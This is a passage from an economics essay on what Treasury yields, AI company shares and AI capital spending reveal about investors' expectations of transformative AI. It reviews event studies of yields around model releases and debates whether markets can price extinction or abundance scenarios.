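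This estimate is too high because each further rise in the yield takes a percentage off a price that has already fallen. For a bond that makes a single payment in twenty years, a rise from 1.6 to 4.6 percent cuts the price by 44 percent. The estimate also leaves out the cost of waiting, since a short seller owes the bond's interest to the lender, though the cash from the sale may earn interest too. Yields could also fall before they rise. If they fell by one percentage point, the bond would gain 22 percent, and a short seller who could not put up more collateral would have to close the position at a loss.

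Chow and colleagues estimate that about $1 trillion is at stake in the Treasury market as a whole. They multiplied an average duration of 4 years by 3 percentage points and by the $17 trillion of bonds in private hands, which gives about $2 trillion. They then counted only the part of the effect that comes from bonds with more than ten years to run, which is roughly half.

Thirty-year real yields rose about 1.4 percentage points between the end of 2022 and August 2026. A rise of that size would cut the price of a twenty-year bond by almost a quarter, before interest. Most observers explain the rise without reference to a transformation, so someone who shorted bonds because of AI could have made money for unrelated reasons.

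It is hard to say how far to trust market prices on such a question. Chow and colleagues point to 1954, when the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had soared after the first hydrogen bomb tests and correctly inferred that lithium was the bomb's secret ingredient. Readers of their post countered with the pandemic, when American shares began to crash on 20 February 2020, weeks after some members of the same forum had started stocking up. One reader defended the market, noting that 21 February was the first day on which three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Either way, the delay lasted only weeks and investors could soon see whether they had been right, whereas someone who buys a thirty-year bond gets no such feedback.

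A LessWrong reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that clients reward fund managers for picking the right shares, but nobody pays them to work out whether the world has a 1 or a 10 percent chance of ending and then advise clients to spend their money. This is a good reason to doubt that professionals will correct households' saving, but a weaker reason to doubt bond prices. Bond managers earn money by forecasting yields, though few of them can wait ten years to be proved right.

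### Profits that come too late

The main objection comes from a forum post by Jakob (2023), *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*. EMH stands for "efficient market hypothesis" and AGI for "artificial general intelligence". Jakob accepts for the sake of argument that a transformation would bring either extinction or widely shared abundance. A bet that pays out afterwards would then be nearly useless to the winner, who would be either dead or too rich to care about the money.

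Jakob illustrates this with a machine that pays its owner $100 the day after the transformation. Nobody would buy it on the last day before the transformation, because the $100 will be worth nothing to them. Nobody would buy it the day before that either, because they could not resell it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the machine is worthless today even if everyone knows it will pay. Anyone who buys it is hoping to resell it to someone who overvalues it.

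Jakob grants that a short position differs from the machine because yields might rise before the transformation. But he thinks they would rise only if a very large number of ordinary people decided to save less. A bet on higher yields is therefore a bet that these people will see what is coming early enough for the winner to enjoy the money.

Caleb Maresca, whose models of AI and saving appeared earlier, answered in the comments by running the induction the other way. If traders know that households will cut their saving one day before the transformation, they should short bonds two days before. Other traders who foresee this should short them three days before, and so on. Jakob replied that profits would still be worth so much less after a transformation that traders would need overwhelming evidence to act.

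Both inductions are valid, but they start from different final days. Jakob's starts from a day when money has already become useless, and Maresca's from one when yields have risen and money is still useful. Which induction applies depends on whether a day like Maresca's will come, and that depends on the kind of transformation.

If AI killed everyone overnight and without warning, a short seller would have no time to spend the winnings. Chow and colleagues concede this, though they think it requires both a very sudden takeover and a deep distrust of markets. But in their scenario for beneficial AI, with growth of 30 percent a year and log utility, a unit of consumption takes more than two and a half years to lose half its value. Once everyone could see that growth had reached 30 percent and would stay there, the real interest rate would be about 31 percent, and a twenty-year bond would lose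 99 percent of its price. A short seller would then have years to spend the winnings. Jakob's argument is therefore strong for sudden extinction or sudden abundance, but weak for a boom that takes several years.

The bet can be worth making even if most of the winnings would come too late to spend. Suppose a believer sees a 50 percent chance of a transformation and shorts 100 units of twenty-year bonds. Waiting costs 5 units in interest and fees, and a 3-point rise in yields would bring in 44 units. For a small bet, the believer breaks even if there is about an 11 percent chance that yields rise this much in time to spend the money. If yields rise only when a transformation is coming, breaking even requires other investors to recognize it in time in 23 percent of the cases where one is coming.

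Another reader of Jakob's post explained why this mispricing might last longer than others. Normally, investors who spot an error make money, which lets them bet more, and others notice their success and copy them. Here the largest profits come at the end, so believers may go years without making much money or being noticed. Someone who shorts bonds early may give up before the price moves if public opinion stops changing for a long time.

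### Borrowing to spend

A believer who borrows and spends the money now doesn't need anyone else to change their mind, and neither do the philanthropists who might borrow to pay for work on AI safety. In the opening example, a believer whose borrowing is too small to affect the 2.8 percent rate would borrow about a third of a year's consumption.

An investor who shorts a bond generally can't spend the proceeds, because the broker keeps them as collateral and asks for more on top. So a trade meant to pay early pays late, which exposes it to Jakob's objection. A fixed-rate mortgage comes closer to what the believer wants, because the borrower can spend the money and the lender can't demand it back when yields move. But banks limit mortgages according to income and the value of the house, so many believers could borrow much less than they would like.

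Rich believers are limited instead by how much they can usefully spend on themselves. Jakob notes that the world's balance sheets add up to at least $500 trillion and that the world saves between a quarter and a third of its output each year. He concludes that something like tens of millions of people would have to save less before interest rates moved.

That figure is reasonable for household saving. World output is at least $100 trillion a year, so people save at least $25 trillion. If ten million people each saved $30,000 less, total saving would fall by $300 billion, or about 1 percent.

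But companies can also use up the world's savings, and far fewer people make that decision. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle planned to invest about $374 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, according to figures collected by Wachter and Wachter. This puts as much pressure on the supply of savings as twelve million households each saving $30,000 less. Interest rates can therefore respond to the beliefs of a few boards long before most savers have thought about AI.

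### Buying AI shares instead

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, disputed Jakob's claim that investors can't profit from believing in an early transformation. In an April 2023 comment on Jakob's post, he wrote that he knew many investors who expected one soon and were betting on it by buying AI shares, which they expected to return more than bonds. They also liked cheap thirty-year mortgages. These investors gave weight to futures in which society is not completely overturned and property still counts. Shulman thought such futures plausible partly because governments racing to build AI would need chips and talent, and so would have reason to promise suppliers that they would be paid afterwards.

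Jakob agreed with all of this, and said his post had only taken over the assumptions of the argument it criticised. The two views are compatible because a share can gain far more than a short position. The most a short seller can gain is the price of the bond. Under log utility, if everyone is thirty times richer, each unit of that gain is worth a thirtieth of what it would be worth today. But a share in a successful AI company might rise thirtyfold, and thirty units at a thirtieth of the value are worth as much as one unit today. Maresca similarly noted that a person might still care about the difference between a trillion dollars and a quadrillion. With γ = 2, however, the thirty units would be worth only a thirtieth of one unit today, so only people whose marginal utility falls slowly should buy shares mainly for their payoff in an abundant future.

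Believers who buy shares still affect the interest rate. Suppose the minority in the opening example could also buy the majority's claims on output in the abundant future. The majority would sell these claims cheaply because it expects them never to pay. Instead of borrowing to spend, the minority would give up part of its ordinary consumption next year for a larger share of the abundance. The interest rate would be 8.2 percent, compared with 9.9 percent when the groups could trade only loans.

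Shulman also doubted the need to infer investors' beliefs from interest rates, since people could read what investors wrote and talk to them. In his experience as of 2023, most of the money in AI shares, and nearly all the money in the much larger bond market, belonged to people who did not expect explosive progress. If that is still true, low interest rates reflect investors' beliefs fairly well but are weak evidence about AI, because most of these investors haven't examined the question.

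### Why share prices are hard to read

In an appendix to their post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called it futile to look in share prices for investors' beliefs about transformative AI. Shares become worthless if AI causes extinction, so fear and hope about AI move share prices in opposite directions, whereas both raise interest rates. The companies that build transformative AI might not keep the profits, because a government could nationalise them or because they had promised to limit their earnings, as OpenAI had at the time. Those companies might also not be listed on a stock exchange.

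Even good news about growth can lower share prices. A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at a rate that rises with expected growth. In the basic model without uncertainty, the price of a claim on all future output, divided by this year's output, is approximately

1/(r − g) = 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g).

With log utility, growth does not affect the ratio of the claim's price to output. If ρ is 1 percent, the claim costs 100 times a year's output whether the economy grows by 2 or 30 percent. With γ = 2, raising growth from 2 to 30 percent cuts the ratio from 33 to about 3. With γ = 0.9, raising growth from 2 to just 5 percent increases it from 125 to 200. Chow and colleagues at one point state the condition backwards, saying that growth lowers share prices when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/γ, is above one. Their numerical example has the direction right.

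Comparing AI companies with other companies removes much of this problem, since the same interest rate applies to both. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* makes this comparison.

According to the appendix to that 2023 paper, if investors expected such a technology, we should see high interest rates, high prices for AI companies and for what AI needs, such as chips and electricity, and low prices for companies that AI could replace.

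High relative prices for AI shares could still reflect fear of AI as well as hope, since households in Chen's model buy these shares as insurance. In the model, most of the premium they pay would disappear if they could also buy stakes in private AI companies. No one knows what a company like Nvidia would be worth if investors expected nothing unusual from AI.

In early 2023, Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. According to rumour, it could receive at most $105 billion in return. A reader of the appendix multiplied the $105 billion by ten, because Microsoft's shares traded at ten times its revenue, and concluded that the deal should raise the company's value by $1 trillion, or about 60 percent. This was a mistake, because the multiple applied to yearly revenue and the $105 billion might arrive over many years. When Microsoft announced the deal, its shares rose by about 1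 percent. Investors may have expected little from OpenAI, or they may have expected the deal, in which case the share price already reflected it.

### What AI spending implies about growth

Investment shows more directly what managers expect, because they lose money if they build too much. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter used it to estimate how much more productive AI would have to become. The same five companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 came to about $755 billion. No company had published a forecast for 2027, so they estimated $1.09 trillion from contracts and other disclosures.

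Their method assumes that a company adds equipment until the last unit just covers its cost. If AI equipment and the work done with it become 2.7 times as productive, in the sense their model uses, the company will want 2.7 times as much equipment. They can therefore calculate the productivity from the amount of equipment.

Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that spending in 2022 only replaced what wore out, which implies an initial stock of $620 billion. Multiplying that stock by 2.7 in one year, then replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three, costs about $2.45 trillion. This matches what the five companies are expected to spend from 2024 to 2027. If managers expected a smaller gain in productivity, they would be investing at a loss.

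Much of the spending in 2022 went to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. If only half of it was for AI, and the other half has continued unchanged, the same formula gives a productivity gain of 4.4 times instead of 2.7. But the gain then applies to a sector half the size, so the effect on GDP is almost the same, at about 5 percent.

Wachter and Wachter also assume a 50 percent chance of another gain of the same size in 2029, and the same chance in 2030.

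| Further gains | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The average addition is 26 percent, or a little over 3 percent a year for seven years. But only the 5 percent in the top row comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chances to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, and the result depends heavily on them. Even 5 percent is far more than the 0.7 percent or so that Daron Acemoglu estimates AI will add to productivity over ten years, based on the tasks it can perform.

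Wachter and Wachter base their long-run forecast on share prices. In May 2026, dividends on large American companies were 1.06 percent of share prices. Wachter and Wachter add a 5 percent equity premium to the thirty-year TIPS yield of 2.7 percent, which gives a required return of about 8 percent. Since dividends provide about 1 percent, investors must expect them to grow by about 7 percent a year, which fits a 4 percent yearly chance of another productivity gain after 2030. This estimate is fragile. With a premium of 4 percent, expected growth would be a percentage point lower. Share buybacks also raise dividends per share even if the economy grows no faster.

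The investment figures reflect what managers believe, and managers can be wrong together, as they were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. The companies may also be competing for a market that only one or two can win, in which case each company's spending could make sense by itself while the total is too high. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The implied productivity gain ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so competition alone does not explain the spending. But if some of the companies fail, the economy will have less equipment and less growth than the total spending suggests.

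Such expectations need not raise interest rates much. Wachter and Wachter use recursive preferences with an elasticity of 1 and risk aversion of 3. In the limiting case where AI makes up the whole economy, the safe rate rises from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, while the equity premium rises from 0.4 to 3.5 percent. With log utility, the safe rate would rise by about 2 percentage points. Treasury yields might rise even less than the safe rate, because faster growth would make the government's debt easier to repay. They estimate that a lower risk of default could offset 0.2 to 0.4 of a point, leaving a rise of between a tenth and a third of a point for investors with risk aversion of 3.

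## Treasury yields around AI model releases

Economists can learn what bond investors expect from AI by looking at how yields move when news about it arrives. The basic model predicts that real yields will rise if a new AI model makes explosive growth or extinction look closer. But Andrews and Farboodi found that around major releases, yields on US government bonds fell by an average of more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

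### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the paper covers the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies most often near the top of a public leaderboard. They released major models on 30 dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose bonds over shares because a safe bond's payments are fixed, so its price changes only when investors change how they value future money.

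Some people learn about a model before the public does. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release. The study therefore follows yields from 15 or 30 trading days before each release to the same number of days after it. Most of the fall in yields began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

Windows this long overlap, especially in 2025, which had 16 of the 30 dates. August 6, 2025, for example, was one day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, one day before OpenAI released GPT-5, and 20 trading days after xAI released Grok 4. To separate these influences, Andrews and Farboodi use a regression:

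Δy_t = Σ_τ Σ_j α_j · 1{t = τ + j} + ε_t.

Here Δy_t is the change in a yield on day t, τ runs over the release dates, and j runs over the days in the window. The term in braces includes α_j only when day t comes j trading days after release τ (or before it, if j is negative). So α_j is the typical change in the yield j trading days from a release, and ε_t is everything else that moved yields that day. The expected change on August 6 is α_1 + α_−1 + α_20. The estimates of α_j over the whole window add up to the total change around a typical release.

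The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that overlapping effects add up. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, but ignoring the overlap would be worse.

### Could it be chance?

Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI. To see how often a fall this large would occur by chance, Andrews and Farboodi chose random trading days as placebo dates, matching the number of real releases in each year. They ran the same regression on these dates and repeated the process 5,000 times. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect. For the ten-year Treasury bond, it is below 0.01 with the 15-day windows and 0.04 with the 30-day ones.

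This test assumes that release dates are random within each year, but they may not be. A company can rush out a model when a rival releases one, and in November 2025 three of the releases came within a week. A second test keeps the real dates and shifts the series of yield changes backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. If releases don't affect yields, the true alignment should give results similar to the shifted ones. This time-shift test allows releases to cluster, but it assumes that yield changes follow the same statistical pattern throughout, which is doubtful for a period that began while the Federal Reserve was still raising rates quickly. It also needs a long stretch of later data, so it leaves out the last eight dates. For the ten-year bond it gives p-values of 0.04 and 0.19.

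Andrews and Farboodi study twelve bonds (seven ordinary and five inflation-linked), so one could easily look unusual by chance. To correct for this, they also compare the most extreme of the twelve changes with the most extreme change in each placebo draw or shift. This gives one corrected p-value for each test and window.

They then divide the releases using a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when a single AI system will first pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13.

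| Corrected p-values | Placebo dates, 15 days | Placebo dates, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the forecast forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed it back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only one of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Doubling the smaller p-value to account for testing two windows gives 0.078 with placebo dates and 0.16 with the time shift. For the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward, the same calculation gives 0.014 and 0.06. The evidence that yields fall is therefore moderate for releases in general and fairly good for those that brought the forecast forward.

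A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for the other does not establish that the groups differ. In a third, more direct test, Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and compared the two rankings. In the 15-day windows, the more a release brought the forecast forward, the more yields tended to fall. The correlation is 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds, and the corrected p-value for all twelve bonds is 0.003. In the 30-day windows, the correlation for the same bonds drops to 0.22 and the corrected p-value rises to 0.44. The longer windows may include too much other news, or the shorter ones may exaggerate the link.

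### Robustness

A few unusual dates could produce an average like this. For example, GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when yields were falling for other reasons. Leaving out any single date changes the results little, but leaving out two or three can make the fall around encouraging releases statistically insignificant, though yields still fall.

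Andrews and Farboodi also controlled for stock-market volatility, the tone of economic news and surprises in economic data, and the fall in yields around encouraging releases remained significant at longer maturities. The same was true when they drew the placebo dates only from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions or days with new figures on inflation, jobs or retail sales. This makes it less likely that the fall occurred only because AI companies tend to release models around events that lower yields.

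The results are less stable in smaller samples. Yields fell around encouraging releases in each of three periods (up to the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025), but the estimates are imprecise. Around discouraging releases, yields fell in some periods and rose in others. Adding 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek preserves the general pattern but makes it less statistically significant.

Christensen and Rudebusch ran a separate study with much shorter windows, from the day before a release to the day after. They used 26 release dates, nearly the same as in the other study, but moved Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 2025 to December 2024 to match Google's change log. They estimated the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead in four ways. Across all the release windows, each estimate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, or about one basis point per release.

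Over the whole period since 2020 or 2021, the same estimates rose by about a percentage point. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, a note by the bond investment firm PIMCO, reports a similar contrast. The real rate for the five years starting five years ahead fell by a total of about 100 basis points on 43 release days since January 2023, but rose by about 100 over the full period. These studies add little independent evidence, since they look at much the same bonds on much the same days. But they show that whatever raised real yields in these years did so mostly on other days. News about AI could still have caused some of the rise. For example, companies often announce spending on data centres with their quarterly results, and a study of model releases would miss the effect of those announcements.

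### Two bonds that pay on the same date

Yields may have fallen because investors became less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of boundless abundance. Andrews and Farboodi check this by comparing an ordinary Treasury bond with an inflation-linked one that pays on the same date, the same test applied earlier to the yields of November 2026.

Let S be the probability that money still has value on that date. The price of any payment Y is then

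V(Y) = S × E[MY | M > 0],

where M is the stochastic discount factor. When we divide one bond's price by the other's, S cancels. Suppose investors had seen a 20 percent chance that money would be worthless in ten years, and a new model reduced it to 19 percent. S would rise from 0.80 to 0.81, so both prices would rise by 1.25 percent and both yields would fall by about 0.12 percentage points. The ratio of the prices would stay the same.

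In the data, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones at long maturities around the 30 releases. The change is marginally significant from nine years upwards and grows stronger with maturity. A lower chance of extinction or boundless abundance therefore cannot be the only thing that changed. The most natural additional explanation is a fall in expected inflation, which would raise the prices of ordinary bonds but not of inflation-linked ones.

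The test doesn't rule out that the whole fall in inflation-linked yields came from a lower chance of extreme outcomes, because lower expected inflation could account for the extra fall in ordinary yields. The ratio also doesn't show whether S rose, fell or stayed the same, because S cancels out.

### From yields to beliefs

To put numbers on the possible changes in belief, Andrews and Farboodi use a simple version of the basic model. They look at forward rates, the rates investors can lock in today for loans that start later, in this case ten years from now. They assume that by then any effect of AI on long-run growth has begun. For a loan that then runs for n years, the forward rate is approximately

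f = ρ + δ + γg − γ²nσ²/2.

Here g is expected growth in consumption, δ is the yearly probability of an extreme outcome that makes money worthless, and σ² measures uncertainty about long-run growth. Without the last term, the equation is the Ramsey rule with δ added to time preference. Uncertainty about long-run growth matters more for longer loans because a mistake about the growth rate compounds. If releases had made investors more uncertain about long-run growth, forward rates for long loans would have fallen more than those for short ones.

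They did not. Relative to ordinary dates, forward rates on inflation-linked bonds fell by about 0.098 percentage points around the average release, and the fall hardly varied with the length of the loan. Only about 1 percent of placebo draws produced as large a fall. In this model, then, either g or δ must have changed, and their changes must satisfy

Δδ + γΔg = −0.098.

If only the yearly probability of an extreme outcome changed, it fell by 0.098 percentage points. If only expected growth changed, it fell by 0.098/γ, or 0.049 points with γ = 2. The two changes affect a saver equally, because growth that is 0.049 points slower makes marginal utility fall 0.098 points a year more slowly, and the lower risk raises the yearly chance that someone will be able to use the money by 0.098 points. Bond yields depend only on the combined effect, so investors could even have raised their growth forecasts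 by 0.05 points if they also lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.2 points.

The changes become implausibly large when multiplied by 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, most of the 1.8 percent that Chow and colleagues assumed for ordinary growth. Alternatively, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Investors would have had to start with a probability of at least 2.93 percent, close to the 3 to 4 percent a year assumed in the 2023 calibration for most of the 2030s and 2040s. They would then have had to lower their estimate by most of that amount during three years of rapid progress in AI.

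But multiplying by 30 overstates the total, because these figures are simple averages around each release and, unlike the regression, don't correct for overlapping windows. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, more than twice the number of trading days in the period, so the multiplication counts many of the same movements several times.

Andrews and Farboodi have also become more cautious about this reading. In the September 2025 version, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, they interpreted the falls in yields as lower expected growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both. By July 2026 they regarded the economic model's assumptions as implausible and gave equal space to explanations in which AI raises growth and yields still fall.

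### Open-weight models

Nearly all the models in the main sample are closed, meaning only their developer can freely run or modify them. Anyone can download, adapt and run an open-weight model on their own computers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the study with 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones. By 15 trading days after a release, thirty-year Treasury yields had fallen by about 18 basis points around closed models and risen by about 13 around open ones. With all 47 pooled, the effect was close to zero.

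The difference of 30 basis points is highly significant, but the rise around open releases is less certain, with a p-value of 0.06. When Björkegren used the median change instead of the regression, most of the rise was within the range that random dates produce. In tests on placebo dates, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 91 or 92 percent of the time, so the standard errors are slightly too small. Yields on inflation-linked bonds moved less, falling 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases and rising 7 to 9 around open ones, because expected inflation moved in the same directions.

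Open-weight and closed releases are hard to separate when they come close together. OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS on August 5, 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later, so their 31-day windows share 29 days. The regression can divide the yield movement on those days between the two releases only by using how yields behaved around other releases.

Open models also tend to be less capable, and many come from China. Björkegren checked whether yields responded differently depending on a model's performance, its distance from the best model of the time, or, among open models, whether the developer was Chinese. None of these mattered nearly as much as whether the model was open. Neither did the direction in which the Metaculus forecast moved, which seems to conflict with Andrews and Farboodi. Pooling open and closed models may explain the conflict. If good news about AI lowers yields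 when the model is closed and raises them when it is open, the two effects cancel in a sample where half the models are open. Björkegren's separate estimates for the two groups were in those directions, but they were extremely imprecise.

If the pattern is real, yields are responding to more than the pace of AI progress, since open and closed models use similar technology. One explanation is that firms adapting open models may need to build their own computing capacity, which raises the demand for loans. Another is that open models spread the gains more widely. Björkegren cites research finding that they cost 70 to 90 percent less to use than closed models of similar ability. Cheap AI would make ordinary households richer, so an extra unit of savings would be worth less to them, while closed AI might enrich mainly its owners. I think this second explanation fits the evidence best, but nobody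 has tested it directly.

### Safer government debt

All the readings so far treat Treasury bonds as safe. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay Kung and Paron wrote with Hanno Lustig in April 2026, drops that assumption. The government repays its debt out of future surpluses, meaning tax revenue minus spending other than interest. Faster growth raises tax revenue a lot and spending only a little. According to the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion, while mandatory spending, mainly on pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. Good news about AI can therefore lower Treasury yields by making the debt safer, even though investors expect faster growth.

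The essay estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent. This allows for the rise in the safe real interest rate that the Ramsey rule would suggest. The essay puts the resulting fall in Treasury yields at about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. Ten-year yields fell by an average of 9 basis points over fifteen days around the 17 releases in an earlier sample. Using the 70-basis-point estimate, investors would need to expect only about 0.013 percentage points more growth after each release to explain this fall, or about a fifth of a point in total after all 17.

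These changes in belief are much more plausible than those the basic model requires, but they are far too small to count as a transformation. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but if the fiscal explanation is right, falling yields are consistent with investors expecting AI to be useful but not transformative.

The calculation depends heavily on surpluses after 2055. Kung and Paron value the surpluses of the next thirty years at minus $12.5 trillion, so the debt has a positive value today only because they assume large surpluses after that. They choose the size of those later surpluses to match the current price of the debt. Congress could also spend the gains from AI or cut taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

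Andrews and Farboodi used credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, to test whether the releases made the US government less likely to default. If they had, this insurance should have become cheaper, but the price of five-year insurance moved much as it did around random dates, apart from a few days early in the window. They also reasoned that if the government became safer and companies did not, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should widen after good news about AI. Instead, it widened around the releases that pushed the forecast back. This test is less informative than the first because AI could also change the risk of lending to companies.

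The evidence from default swaps is weaker than it looks. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig 2026) examines days with important news about the federal deficit. Treasury yields rise after bad news, and have risen much more since the pandemic, but the price of default swaps shows no systematic change. Investors seem to worry less about an outright default than about inflation. They also demand a higher term premium, the extra yield for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones, and give up less yield in exchange for the safety and easy resale of Treasuries. Good fiscal news from AI could therefore lower yields without affecting default swaps.

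Christensen and Rudebusch's results are harder to reconcile with this account. Their estimates remove term premiums from real yields, and two of the four also remove the effects of how easily investors can trade the bonds. The remainder is the short-term real rate that investors expect, which should rise if they expect faster growth, but it fell. PIMCO, using one of the same four models, attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to lower term premiums. Safer debt may therefore explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it, though each of these estimates depends on a model that could be wrong. Yields also rose around open-weight releases, which this account doesn't easily explain, since those releases should raise growth and tax revenue too.

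### Why yields did not rise after disappointing releases

Several explanations predict the fall in yields around the 17 encouraging releases. Maresca's wage earners, Caballero's capitalists and Chen's household would all have more reason to save after good news about AI. The fiscal explanation also predicts a fall. The basic model can produce one only if investors lowered their growth forecasts, became less worried about extinction or became less hopeful of abundance, just as forecasters were starting to expect general AI sooner. Higher demand for investment would raise yields, so it can't explain the fall.

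Share prices do little to narrow the list. Rising AI wealth should raise the share prices of AI companies, but neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia moved much differently around releases than around random dates. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private during the period, so much of the gain could have gone to their owners without affecting public share prices.

None of these explanations by itself accounts for the 13 discouraging releases. If yields fall when AI seems closer, they should rise when it seems further away, but on average they did not rise after these releases. The fiscal explanation is slightly asymmetric. Kung and Paron calculate that an extra percentage point of growth would raise the value of the debt by 108 percent, while a point less would lower it by 87 percent. But for changes of a hundredth of a point, the gain and the loss would be practically equal.

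Andrews and Farboodi use the forecasts of human-level AI before 2040 mentioned earlier to suggest that the 13 releases were not really bad news. The forecast probability rose around three of them, fell around one and stayed the same around the rest. The average rise was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the 17 encouraging releases. On this measure, the 13 releases were also good news, but weaker. Any explanation in which good news lowers yields therefore implies a smaller fall around the 13, which is roughly what happened.

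There is little evidence for this. By the autumn of 2023 the forecast was consistently above 95 percent and had little room to rise, so almost all of the movement comes from releases in 2022 and 2023. Only two of the 13 discouraging releases were in those years.

Uncertainty could also produce the asymmetry. If every surprising release, good or bad, makes people less sure of the future and so more eager to save, this would add to the fall in yields after good news and offset the rise after bad news. The forward rates show no sign of greater uncertainty about long-run growth, but they are a poor measure of people's uncertainty about their own jobs, which is what matters in Maresca's account.

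There may also be no asymmetry to explain. With only 13 discouraging releases, random movements in yields could easily hide a modest rise.
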